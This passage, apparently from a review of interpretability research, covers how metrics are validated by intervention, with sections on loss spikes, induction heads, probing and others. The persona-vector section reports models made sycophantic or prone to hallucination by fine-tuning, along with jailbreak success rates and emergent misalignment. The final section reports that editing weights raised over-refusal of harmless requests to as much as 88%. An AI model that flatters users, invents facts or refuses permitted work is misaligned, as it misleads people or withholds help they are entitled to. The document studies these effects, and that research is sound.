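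Chen and colleagues did something similar, but only for the last layer, which produces the logits. They studied a slower failure, in which training looks healthy for a long time and then the loss rises and never recovers. The logits grow very large before the loss rises, so their size looks like a natural cause.

In exact arithmetic, however, adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities. But the 16-bit format common in training rounds coarsely, and near 1,000 it can represent only multiples of 4. Adding 1,000 to logits of 0 and 1 therefore makes both 1,000, and the model assigns the two answers equal probability.

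Chen and colleagues separated logit size from rounding by changing the precision of the last layer. In models with 28 million parameters, training failed first at the lowest precision and later with a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. With 32-bit arithmetic, the logits still grew, but training stayed stable to the end. Large logits alone were therefore not enough to cause the failure. Replacing Adam with SGD with momentum in the last layer kept both the logits and the rounding error small, and also prevented the failure.

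This is good evidence about one kind of spike, because the researchers changed precision and logit growth separately, and rounding error rose sharply before each failure. Faster spikes depended strongly on the normalisation layers. Giving these layers a learned scale greatly reduced the faster spikes in five pairs of runs with matching seeds.

A loss spike can occur without varied data. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes one in a model with two weights and a single training example. If training starts where the loss curves too sharply for the learning rate, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold in two steps. The weights then settle at a flatter minimum with a curvature of 2.01, just below the limit of 2/0.95 ≈ 2.11 at which steps become unstable. According to the paper, it is an open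 question whether spikes in large pretraining runs work this way.

### Overfitting when the text repeats

The title of *Forking* refers to a sudden split between the training and validation losses, not to branching a run. An AI agent was searching for changes to a small language model that would lower its validation loss. In one experiment, the model ran out of new text and began training on the same text again. The training loss kept falling, but the validation loss levelled off or rose, and the gap widened abruptly with each new pass.

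The researchers had recorded too many statistics about the weights, gradients and updates to inspect them all by eye. To narrow them down, they trained the same model on four schedules that repeated the text in different ways.

| Schedule | Gap between the losses |
|---|---|
| One section of text, repeated in order | Opened sharply after the repeat began at step 338 |
| Two sections, repeated in order | Stayed small until the repeat began at step 683 |
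| Documents drawn at random from one section | Opened gradually |
| 50 new batches, then the same 50 again, and so on | Widened and narrowed about every 100 steps |

A statistic had to pass five tests. On the second schedule, its values around step 350 had to differ from those around step 700. Around step 350, when only the first schedule had begun to repeat, its values had to differ between the first two schedules. Its change around that step had to be larger on the first schedule than with random sampling, and its values there had to differ clearly from those both before and after. On the last schedule, it had to follow the 100-step cycle.

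This is a much better filter than correlation over time, because a statistic that merely drifts during training will fail it. But an effect of the split could pass as easily as a cause. The researchers also chose the thresholds by judgement, and write that the scores "were not significance tests or causal evidence".

The statistics that passed pointed to lookup tables that the agent had added to the model. These tables store a learned list of numbers for each recent pair or triple of tokens, which helps the model predict the next token. The updates to the tables grew when the text began to repeat. The researchers then retrained the model with the same seed and the tables disabled. The split disappeared, and the final validation loss was 1.0768 bits per byte, compared with 1.6769 for the full model.

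Disabling the tables shows that they contributed to the split in this set-up, but it doesn't test the size of the table updates, the metric that led the researchers to the tables. Another experiment in *Forking*, on a simpler model, comes closer to testing that metric. The researchers trained the tables during the first pass and then froze them, so all later table updates were zero. A large gap still developed because the rest of the network could keep learning from the stored values, so large table updates are not necessary for the split.

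But they can make it worse. The researchers took a checkpoint with a small gap and trained it further on new sets of text, making five passes over each set, with the table either frozen or free to change.

| New text | Final gap, table free (nats) | Final gap, table frozen (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| More of the original kind | 2.463 | 0.341 |
| Computer code | 0.924 | 0.198 |
| Mathematics | 0.678 | 0.158 |

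The proposed explanation is that the tables let the model memorise each short context separately. A rare sequence of three tokens may appear in the training text with only one or two of its possible continuations. Each repetition raises the probability the model gives those continuations and lowers the probability it gives all others, so it predicts badly when the validation text continues differently.

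To test this, the researchers left a random 2% of three-token contexts out of the training loss from the start of the second pass. Those contexts stayed in the input, and all the model's weights could still change. During that pass, the gap for the excluded contexts grew by only 0.007 nats, compared with 1.018 in ordinary training. It grew by about 1.0 for another random 2% that stayed in the loss. The extra gap for a context therefore came almost entirely from training repeatedly on that context, not from a change that affected the whole model.

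## Interpretability metrics tested by changing training

Interpretability metrics describe what the parts of a network do, such as which images activate a neuron or which words the network links together. Researchers usually compute them on trained models, where they can easily find a striking structure and assume that the network needed it. They can test this assumption by changing training so that the structure forms less, more or earlier.

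### Class selectivity

The class selectivity index, defined earlier, measures how strongly a neuron prefers one class. A neuron that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.3 for everything else scores (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. The index doesn't measure how much information a neuron carries about an image. A neuron that is fully active for half of the classes and inactive for the rest rules out half of the classes for any image, but scores only about 0.33.

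The first tests ablated neurons in trained networks. Leavitt and Morcos review these studies, whose results seem at first to disagree. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues found that networks with more selective neurons generalised no better than others, and sometimes worse. Ablating the most selective neurons in the early and middle layers also did less damage than ablating random ones. Bolei Zhou and colleagues followed up that year by measuring accuracy for each class separately. Ablating a selective neuron lowered accuracy for particular classes, though not always for the class the neuron responded to most strongly.

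Both results can be true because they concern different outcomes. Suppose a test has ten equally common classes, and ablating a neuron lowers accuracy by 9 percentage points on one class and raises it by 1 point on each of the others. Overall accuracy doesn't change, even though the neuron clearly mattered for the first class. Zhou and colleagues often found this kind of compensation. Another group confirmed the result of Morcos and colleagues for single neurons but, after removing many neurons together, found signs that selectivity helps. This suggests that selective neurons can substitute for one another.

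None of these experiments could show whether a network has to develop selective neurons to learn. Leavitt and Morcos tested this with the penalty described earlier, whose weight α lowers selectivity when it is negative and raises it when it is positive. They averaged selectivity within each layer and then across layers, so that the large layers near the output wouldn't dominate. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective in a classifier. They trained ResNet18 and ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. They used 20 seeds for most settings.

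Before giving the results, they explain what each outcome would mean. If selectivity harms generalisation, as the negative correlation suggested, lowering it should raise accuracy. If networks need selectivity, lowering it should reduce accuracy, and if selectivity is a by-product, accuracy should stay the same.

Moderately lowering selectivity improved ResNet18's accuracy. At α = −1, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and test accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy returned to about its original level. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy further. ResNet50 also gained more than a point at the best penalty strength. On CIFAR-10, lowering selectivity didn't improve accuracy, but the networks could lose most of their selectivity with little loss of accuracy. ResNet20 lost about 2 points when its selectivity fell to a twentieth of the normal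 level, and VGG16 lost about 1 point at a tenth.

Raising selectivity harmed every network. In ResNet18, accuracy fell significantly even at the smallest α, 0.1, and was down to about 25% at α = 5.

A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading selectivity over several neurons instead of losing it. Suppose one neuron's activity is 2 for cats and 1 for dogs, and another's is 1 for cats and 2 for dogs. If these are the only two classes, each neuron has an index of 0.33. But twice the first minus the second gives 3 for cats and 0 for dogs, which has an index of 1, and the next layer can easily compute that combination. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each network for the combination of neurons with the highest selectivity. This maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, but in the other layers it fell as the penalty grew, so there the penalty had removed selectivity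 and not just spread it across neurons.

They also checked whether side effects might explain the harm from raising selectivity. At a dose that already reduced accuracy, most neurons were still active for at least 80% of images, so they hadn't fallen silent for most of them. The class that activated a neuron most also changed at least once for nearly all neurons, which rules out their having become stuck on the first one.

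These checks make fairly secure the main conclusion that image classifiers of this kind can reach their usual accuracy with much less selectivity than they normally develop. The claim that normal selectivity harms them is weaker, because it rests on the gains on Tiny ImageNet, where accuracy was low to begin with and many kinds of extra penalty might have helped. Training with a similarly strong penalty on an unrelated property of the neurons would have shown how much of the 2-point gain came from reducing selectivity.

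The effect of changing selectivity also depends on the outcome measured. According to Ranadive and colleagues, Leavitt and Morcos later found that raising selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to cause mistakes), while lowering it made them more robust to naturally occurring distortions.

### The first epoch

Leavitt and Morcos mostly kept the penalty constant throughout training, so they couldn't tell whether selectivity matters more at some times than at others. Ranadive and colleagues tracked selectivity while training ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet dataset. In the early and middle layers, it rose sharply during the first epoch, fell over the next few and then settled. In the last block of layers, it stayed high.

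Their penalty did serious harm when applied from the start of training but very little when applied from epoch 5. It was strong (α = −20) and covered only the early and middle layers. In further runs, starting the penalty at epoch 1, 2, 3 or 4 was about as harmless as starting it at epoch 5, so only the first epoch made a difference. A weaker penalty (α = −1) had little effect even when applied from the start, and it didn't reproduce the gain that Leavitt and Morcos had seen on Tiny ImageNet.

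Ranadive and colleagues conclude that early selectivity is critical for successful training, but one of their controls suggests a narrower claim. When they applied the penalty for only the first four epochs, the network caught up with the ordinary one by about epoch 20. A network penalised throughout training still hadn't caught up after 60 epochs. The lasting harm appeared only in networks that missed the selectivity of the first epoch and stayed under the penalty afterwards.

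It is also unclear how much of the harm comes from selectivity. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs also reduced accuracy, and both the reward and the penalty made the networks predict a few classes far too often at first. Ranadive and colleagues take this to mean that networks learn roughly the right amount of selectivity. But any strong extra term might disrupt a network early in training, and they did not test this with a control penalty unrelated to selectivity.

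Ranadive and colleagues suggest that an untrained network behaves almost like a single linear layer, so selective neurons near the input offer a crude shortcut to the answer. Consistent with this, the layers' activities were very similar to one another in the first epochs. This evidence is only correlational, and the researchers leave the mechanism open.

### Syntactic attention structure

In a transformer, an attention head passes information between words by assigning each word a set of weights over the other words and collecting information from them in proportion to those weights. In BERT, which is trained to fill in hidden words in a text, some heads put much of their weight on grammatically related words, such as from a verb to its object. This pattern is called syntactic attention structure.

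In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) measured grammatical structure in the attention weights by using the weights to link the words in a sentence and counting how many words were linked to the correct partner. Their main outcome was accuracy on BLiMP, a grammar test made up of pairs of nearly identical sentences. The model gets a pair right if it rates the grammatical sentence as more likely, so guessing would score 0.5. They also recorded the loss on hidden words and the average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks for which the model gets some extra training.

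In each of three runs with different seeds, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attention structure appeared abruptly at the start of this drop, and the grammar score jumped shortly afterwards. This order fits the idea that the structure makes grammar possible, but any two abilities that develop one after the other would show the same pattern.

But the amount of structure did not correlate with the models' abilities across seeds, so someone who judged the metric only by its correlation across runs would have rejected it.

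To intervene, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

L = L_words + λ Σ γ(i, j).

L_words is the ordinary loss on hidden words, the sum runs over all pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it. The structure appeared sooner when promoted and didn't spike when suppressed, so the manipulation worked. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were as follows.

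| Training | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure lowered the grammar score and removed the sudden jump in it. Results from the models with promoted structure make it more likely that the missing structure was responsible, rather than the penalty making the model worse at everything. These models had a much higher loss and a lower GLUE score than the suppressed models, yet their grammar was as good as normal, so a generally poor model doesn't have to be poor at grammar.

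That comparison is only a partial control, because grammatical neighbours are often the most informative words in a sentence and the penalty restricts every use of them, grammatical or not. Penalising attention to an equal number of other nearby words would have been a closer control.

The scores support a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' statement that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. The suppressed models still scored 0.67, keeping about seven tenths of the ordinary models' margin over guessing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities.

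One likely reason the structure did not correlate with grammar across seeds, even if it matters, is that the model needs only a certain amount of it. In the runs with promoted structure, the grammar score jumped while the structure was still growing. If every ordinary run passes such a threshold, the remaining differences between runs do not affect grammar, and the correlation is zero. Only an intervention that pushes the structure far below its normal range can then reveal the effect. A lack of correlation across similar runs therefore does not prove that a metric has no effect.

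Promoting the structure improved the loss early on but made it much worse later, and it didn't improve grammar. Chen and colleagues think the structure competes with another way of using the context, which the model would otherwise learn first. Their main evidence is that when the structure was suppressed, the loss dropped at around step 6,000, sooner than the corresponding drop in ordinary models.

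This idea led them to try suppressing the structure only briefly. Removing the penalty after 3,000 steps gave a loss of 1.75, slightly but significantly better than the 1.77 from ordinary training. The differences on GLUE and BLiMP were not significant. Chen and colleagues had tried several durations and chosen 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest test loss at step 100,000, so part of the advantage may be luck. The advantage was not significant in longer runs.

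The harm from bad timing was much clearer. Models did worst when the penalty ended close to the early drop at step 6,000. When it ended even later, the attention structure never appeared suddenly as it usually does, though the final scores were harmed less. A researcher who had tested only one duration could have concluded that temporary suppression helps, harms or permanently prevents the structure.

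### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, the head attends to the word that followed the first "Mrs" and makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley". This is a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier parts of a text to predict later ones without changing its weights.

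Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in large language models. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a narrow window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed nearly constant. Induction heads formed in the same window. Neither change happened in one-layer models.

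The coincidence held across dozens of models, so chance is not a plausible explanation, but a common cause is. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the models might learn at this point to combine the work of several layers, which would enable both induction heads and other mechanisms that improve in-context learning. They had only 15 checkpoints for their large models, so it is less surprising that the two changes seem simultaneous there.

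They therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. An attention head compares a query, computed from the current token, with a key computed from each earlier token. At the second A in the sequence A B … A, an induction head has to find the token that followed the first A, so the key for B must contain information about A. In an ordinary transformer, a head in an earlier layer has to copy that information to B's position, which is why induction heads need two layers.

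Olsson and colleagues gave every key direct access to the previous token:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1).

Each head learns its own mixing share s, between 0 and 1. With these "smeared keys", one-layer models developed the in-context learning they otherwise lacked, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

A one-layer model has no layers to combine, so this rules out the version of the common-cause explanation in which the improvement requires learning to combine layers. The experiment also tests how the ability develops, which removing a head from a finished model can't do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes this point and compares the smeared keys to a forked run. But the models differed in architecture from the start, so they lack the shared history that makes comparisons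 between forks so sensitive.

Smearing the keys also affects more than the induction heads, since any mechanism that uses the previous token would become easier to learn. The safest conclusion is that easy access to the previous token is enough to make the improvement happen earlier, and that induction heads are the most obvious mechanism. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where the change made less difference. They consider their ablations of small trained models stronger evidence, but had no ablations for their largest models.

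### Clamping parts of the circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied why induction heads form so suddenly. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The model had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model could find the answer only in the context. For a long time, the model had learned only to pick one of the two labels it had seen, so accuracy stayed at about 50%. Accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99%. When Singh and colleagues cut the direct route from the first-layer heads to the output of the trained model, accuracy fell only to 99.98%, which confirmed that the induction heads in the second layer mainly solved the task.

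The clamping method fixes chosen activations throughout training at the values that a working circuit would produce, while the rest of the network trains normally. If the loss then falls smoothly and quickly, the clamped parts had been slowing learning.

A small example shows why several parts that learn together can produce a sudden change. Singh and colleagues used vectors, but three numbers are enough. Suppose a network has to learn a, b and c so that their product is 1, with the loss

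½(1 − abc)².

Under gradient descent, a grows at a rate proportional to (1 − abc) × bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this is only about 0.01 at first, because changing a has little effect on abc while b and c are small. As each number grows, it speeds up the other two, so a long plateau ends in a sudden improvement. Clamping b and c at 1 changes the rate for a to 1 − a, which starts at 0.9, about ninety times as fast, and the plateau disappears.

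Singh and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a network with a single induction head in the second layer.

| Clamped part | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Long plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 steps |
| First-layer attention to the previous token | Much as before |
| Everything the first layer contributes | Sharper change, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying of the label to the output | Short plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 steps |
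| The first layer and the copying | Nearly smooth |
| Everything needed to find the right label | Smooth |

The paper concludes that three subcircuits have to develop together. The first passes information about each token on to the next position, the second matches the current image to the earlier one, and the third copies the label to the output. Other researchers had suspected the first two but usually assumed that copying was easy.

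As an independent check, Singh and colleagues changed the data and measured how long the matching and copying subcircuits each took to learn with the other two subcircuits clamped. Adding more classes of character slowed the matching subcircuit but not the copying one, and adding more labels did the reverse. Both changes delayed the full network's sudden improvement, but its loss curve alone couldn't have shown that the reasons were different.

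Clamping is more precise than the smeared keys because it supplies one computation and leaves the architecture unchanged. It supports the claim that the delay and the sudden change in this network occur because each of the three subcircuits' learning depends on the others. But it provides little evidence about whether induction heads account for most in-context learning in language models. Singh and colleagues chose a task that can't be solved without in-context learning, whereas a model trained on ordinary text can lower its loss in many other ways. A clamped network also has a perfect component from the first step, unlike an ordinary network, so the speed-up measures how much the lack of that component slows the others, not how they normally develop.

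Singh and colleagues also trained networks in which only one of the eight second-layer heads was active. Each head could learn the task by itself, though later than the full network did. The extra heads were unnecessary for the final accuracy but made learning faster. Ablation after training would not have shown this. Removing any head except the strongest from the finished network had almost no effect, and removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about 1 point, because the others compensated.

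In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a simplified transformer and task, training stays within 19 dimensions of weight space. In their experiments, only three of these accounted for the appearance of an induction head. These three need not correspond to the three subcircuits that Singh and colleagues found, since the two teams used different models and tasks. The time until the head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length should make it take about four times as long. Researchers can test this prediction by changing only the context length.

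### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a language model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or hallucination (making up facts). In 2025, Runjin Chen and co-workers introduced a method that takes a written description of a trait and derives the direction from average differences in activation between the model's responses.

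The metric is how far fine-tuning moves the model along this direction. If h₀ and h₁ are the average activations before and after fine-tuning and v is the persona vector, the movement is

(h₁ − h₀) · v / |v|.

Barez and colleagues report that this movement correlates strongly with how much the trait changes, whether the change is intended or not. Projecting the training data onto the vector before fine-tuning can also identify examples likely to induce the trait. This only requires the projection to predict the trait, so it would work even if the vector had no effect on it.

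The intervention, called preventative steering, looks backwards at first. During fine-tuning, the researcher *adds* the persona vector to the activations of one layer:

h ← h + cv,

where c sets the strength. After training, the researcher takes the vector away again. The idea is that the added vector already supplies the trait that the training data call for, so the optimiser has no reason to build it into the weights. Suppose the data call for a value of 3 along the direction. Without steering, the weights must supply all 3. If steering supplies 2, the weights need to supply only 1, and that is all that remains once the steering stops.

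Two of the method's inventors applied it to teaching a model new facts in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025), and looked for side effects in training on harmless data. They recommended the method because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on three models and also tested whether it changed how often the models refused harmful requests. They fine-tuned the models on data that induce sycophancy or hallucination, which without steering raised these traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table gives the results at the highest strength, c = 3. The last column is the success rate of attacks that try to get harmful answers from the models trained on hallucination data, first without steering and then with it.

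| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

The traits fell in all six cases, as they should if the direction plays a part in how a model acquires a trait, so in this respect the intervention supports the correlation. The size of the effect varied greatly, though. Steering removed most of Llama's sycophancy but hardly any of its hallucination.

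The last column shows an off-target effect larger than the intended one. Adding the hallucination vector during training made the models much more likely to refuse harmful requests. Most of this change had happened by c = 1.25, when hallucination was still above 96% in every model. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across the strengths in each experiment, so a check of general ability would not have revealed the change.

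In this case the side effect was mostly beneficial. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened the models' refusals, and steering may have counteracted that. With sycophancy, the changes in safety were smaller and depended on the test. For Llama, the attack success rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while unsafe answers on another test fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so differences of this size could easily be noise.

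They also didn't compare the persona vectors with random vectors of the same length. An experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), shows why this control matters. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on data that make models behave badly well beyond the subject of the training. Steering *away* from the persona direction during training raised this broad misbehaviour from 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same size lowered it.

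The reasoning behind preventative steering predicts this rise. If fitting the data requires a value of 3 and steering subtracts 2, the weights have to supply 5, and all 5 remain after the steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt give a similar explanation. Across their experiment and that of Tang and colleagues, adding a persona vector reduced an unwanted behaviour and subtracting one increased it, as one would hope when moving a metric in both directions. But the two experiments used different data and behaviours, and Drake and Eberstadt had only one seed for each condition. The random vector also raises the possibility that some of the improvement from preventative steering comes from disturbing the activations during training, whatever the direction.

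## Interpretability scores tested by intervening on a trained model

The experiments in the last section needed new training runs. It takes much less compute to remove or alter whatever an interpretability score identifies in a trained model and check whether the model behaves differently. In these tests, the score takes the place of the metric, and the model's behaviour is the outcome.

### Probing and amnesic probing

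A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's internal activations. For instance, a probe might use BERT's representation of a word to predict whether the word is a noun or a verb. Even if the probe is accurate, that doesn't prove BERT uses parts of speech when it predicts words.

A probe's accuracy may come from its own training rather than from the representation. Truong describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who gave every word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. At one layer that Voita and Titov examined, a probe was 97.5% accurate on the real labels and 91.9% accurate on the arbitrary ones. The two tasks differed much more in the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help, which was 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 kilobits for the arbitrary ones.

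Even when the information really is in the representation, the rest of the model may ignore it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing the information. Suppose a probe works by projecting a representation h onto a direction w of length 1. Subtracting that component,

h_new = h − (w · h)w,

makes w · h_new zero for every word, so this probe can no longer tell the words apart. Other directions may carry the same information, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the procedure until a probe did no better than always guessing the commonest label. They then passed the edited representations to BERT's final layer and counted how often it still predicted the right word. As a placebo, they removed the same number of random directions.

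In the first experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, and without any removal it was right 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
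| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A probe could read phrase boundaries from BERT's representations far better than chance, but removing that information did no harm. Removing information about grammatical relations did severe damage, but removing random directions did nearly as much, because the procedure took out almost all of the representations' 768 dimensions.

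Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance, since the rank correlation was close to zero (0.085, p = 0.871). This is weak evidence for such a general claim. It rests on six properties, and the damage it counts includes what removing random directions would have caused. Subtracting the random control raises the correlation between probe accuracy and damage to about 0.58, which is still far from significant with six points. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence, because it shows directly that a model can carry readable information without relying on it at that point.

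The removal can also take away more than intended. For example, a word's position in the sentence is related to its grammatical role, so deleting one may partly delete the other. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by giving the correct labels back to the edited model and retraining its last layer. Word-prediction accuracy recovered completely for broad parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so in that case the procedure had also removed other useful information.

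When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, as in BERT's own training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by about a point more than removing random directions, so phrase boundaries did have a small effect. Removing information about broad parts of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although a probe could read that information accurately only in the last layers. Accuracy also fell much more on determiners, such as "the" (from 82.3% to 16.6%), than on nouns (from 42.9% to 34.3%).

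### Concept overlap in chain-of-thought reasoning

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, examined the internals of five models for signs of faithfulness. They had the models answer each question twice, once directly and once after writing out their reasoning, and kept the cases where the two answers agreed.

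The comparison between the two runs used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a model's activations as a mixture of a few active features out of thousands. Each feature was treated as a concept, and the overlap was scored at the position where the model gives its answer. For example, three features might have activations (2, 1, 0) in the direct run and (1, 0, 2) after reasoning.

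- Cosine similarity compares the whole pattern: (2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 2) / (√5 × √5) = 0.4.
- Jaccard similarity divides the number of features active in both runs by the number active in either: 1/3.
- Recall takes the features active in the direct run and divides their total activation after reasoning by their total in the direct run: (1 + 0)/(2 + 1) = 1/3.

For the intervention, Wang and colleagues subtracted the shared features from the direct run's activations and measured

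Δp = probability of the answer before − probability of the answer after.

If the overlap scores reliably indicated what drives the answer, questions with more overlap would have a larger Δp. The table gives the rank correlation between cosine similarity and Δp, averaged over layers, on two sets of science questions (OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy), a logic test (LogiQA) and arithmetic problems (GSM8K).

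| Model | LogiQA | OpenbookQA | ARC-Easy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

The other two scores did no better, with correlations from 0.00 to 0.19 for Jaccard similarity and from −0.02 to 0.19 for recall. Among questions with above-median cosine similarity, 54% had an above-median Δp, where chance would give 50%.

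A ceiling effect may explain part of this weakness. On ARC-Easy, the median Δp for both Qwen models was 1.00, so removing the shared features almost completely eliminated the answer for at least half of the questions, leaving little variation for overlap to predict. But the correlations were just as low for Llama on LogiQA, where the median was 0.12.

The shared features clearly matter to the answer. For Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, removing them lowered the answer's probability by over 0.9 on average, compared with 0.18 for the same number of random features active only in the direct run, and 0.14 for random features chosen to change the activations by the same amount. Removing the same number of the most strongly active features had practically the same effect as removing the shared ones, so the shared features may matter because they are strongly active, whether or not the reasoning also activates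 them.

Δp is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness. For Llama on LogiQA, it fell from 0.20 to 0.06 when Wang and colleagues left intact the features shared on more than 90% of the questions, which suggests that much of the effect came from the multiple-choice format. In a small comparison on the same model and task, Δp correlated weakly with other faithfulness tests, at 0.10 to 0.30. So the overlap scores predict Δp poorly, and it remains uncertain how well either measures faithfulness.

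### Stable rankings of neurons

People who want to shrink a language model or edit its behaviour often rank its neurons by importance. A common check is whether the ranking stays the same when it is computed from different texts. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared this check with an intervention in which they zeroed rows of the model's weight matrices. Each row produces one output of a layer. If a ranking is good, zeroing the rows at the bottom should do little damage and zeroing those at the top should do a lot.

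They measured damage by perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely ones. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of the rows zeroed. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation are attribution methods, which trace how much each row contributes to the output. Wanda multiplies the size of a row's weights by the size of its inputs.

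| Ranking method | Rank correlation between rankings from 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity without the "least important" rows | Perplexity without the "most important" rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.40 million |
| Both attribution methods combined | 0.945 | 66 | 1.54 million |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million |

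The two most stable rankings, Wanda and average activation, were the worst. After losing the rows that either one ranked as dispensable, Llama predicted text worse than if it had guessed at random from its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. These rankings are probably so stable because the sizes of weights and activations depend little on which texts one uses, and that stability has no bearing on whether the model needs the rows.

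Eswar and colleagues also measure each method by the difference between the last two columns, which can be misleading. Relevance propagation is easily the best by that measure, but a model with a perplexity of one million is already useless, so the difference between one million and eight million hardly matters. When they replaced the rows that relevance propagation ranked lowest with random rows from the same layers, perplexity was 459, compared with 830 for the method's own choice, so its choice of rows within each layer made things worse. For integrated gradients, the same control gave a perplexity of 1,301, compared with 98 for the method's own choice, which therefore helped a great deal.

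A ranking that finds generally important rows may miss the rows that cause a particular behaviour. Eswar and colleagues therefore looked for rows that make a model comply with harmful requests but not with harmless ones. They scored each row by how much it favoured tokens that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure", over tokens that begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately". They then subtracted the row's score on matched harmless requests, and a penalty for rows that ordinary language depends on. Zeroing the top rows should make the model refuse harmful requests.

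In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the rows chosen by the attribution methods raised refusals of hateful and criminal requests to between 82% and 95%. Zeroing the rows chosen by average activation lowered refusals of hateful requests from 48.8% to 12.4%. For relevance propagation, the researchers also zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer. With 2% of rows zeroed, the model refused 92.6% of criminal requests with the chosen rows and 26.4% with random ones. Across five kinds of request, the refusal rate was 46 to 77 percentage points higher with the chosen rows. The researchers had picked the best of 36 settings for the chosen rows but not for the random ones. That can't explain the whole gap, because nearby settings came within about 10 to 20 points of the best one.

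The edits had large side effects. For hate and crime, the model refused at most 8% of matched harmless requests, but its refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. For medical and legal requests, relevance propagation required zeroing 10% of the rows, after which the model solved none of the arithmetic problems.

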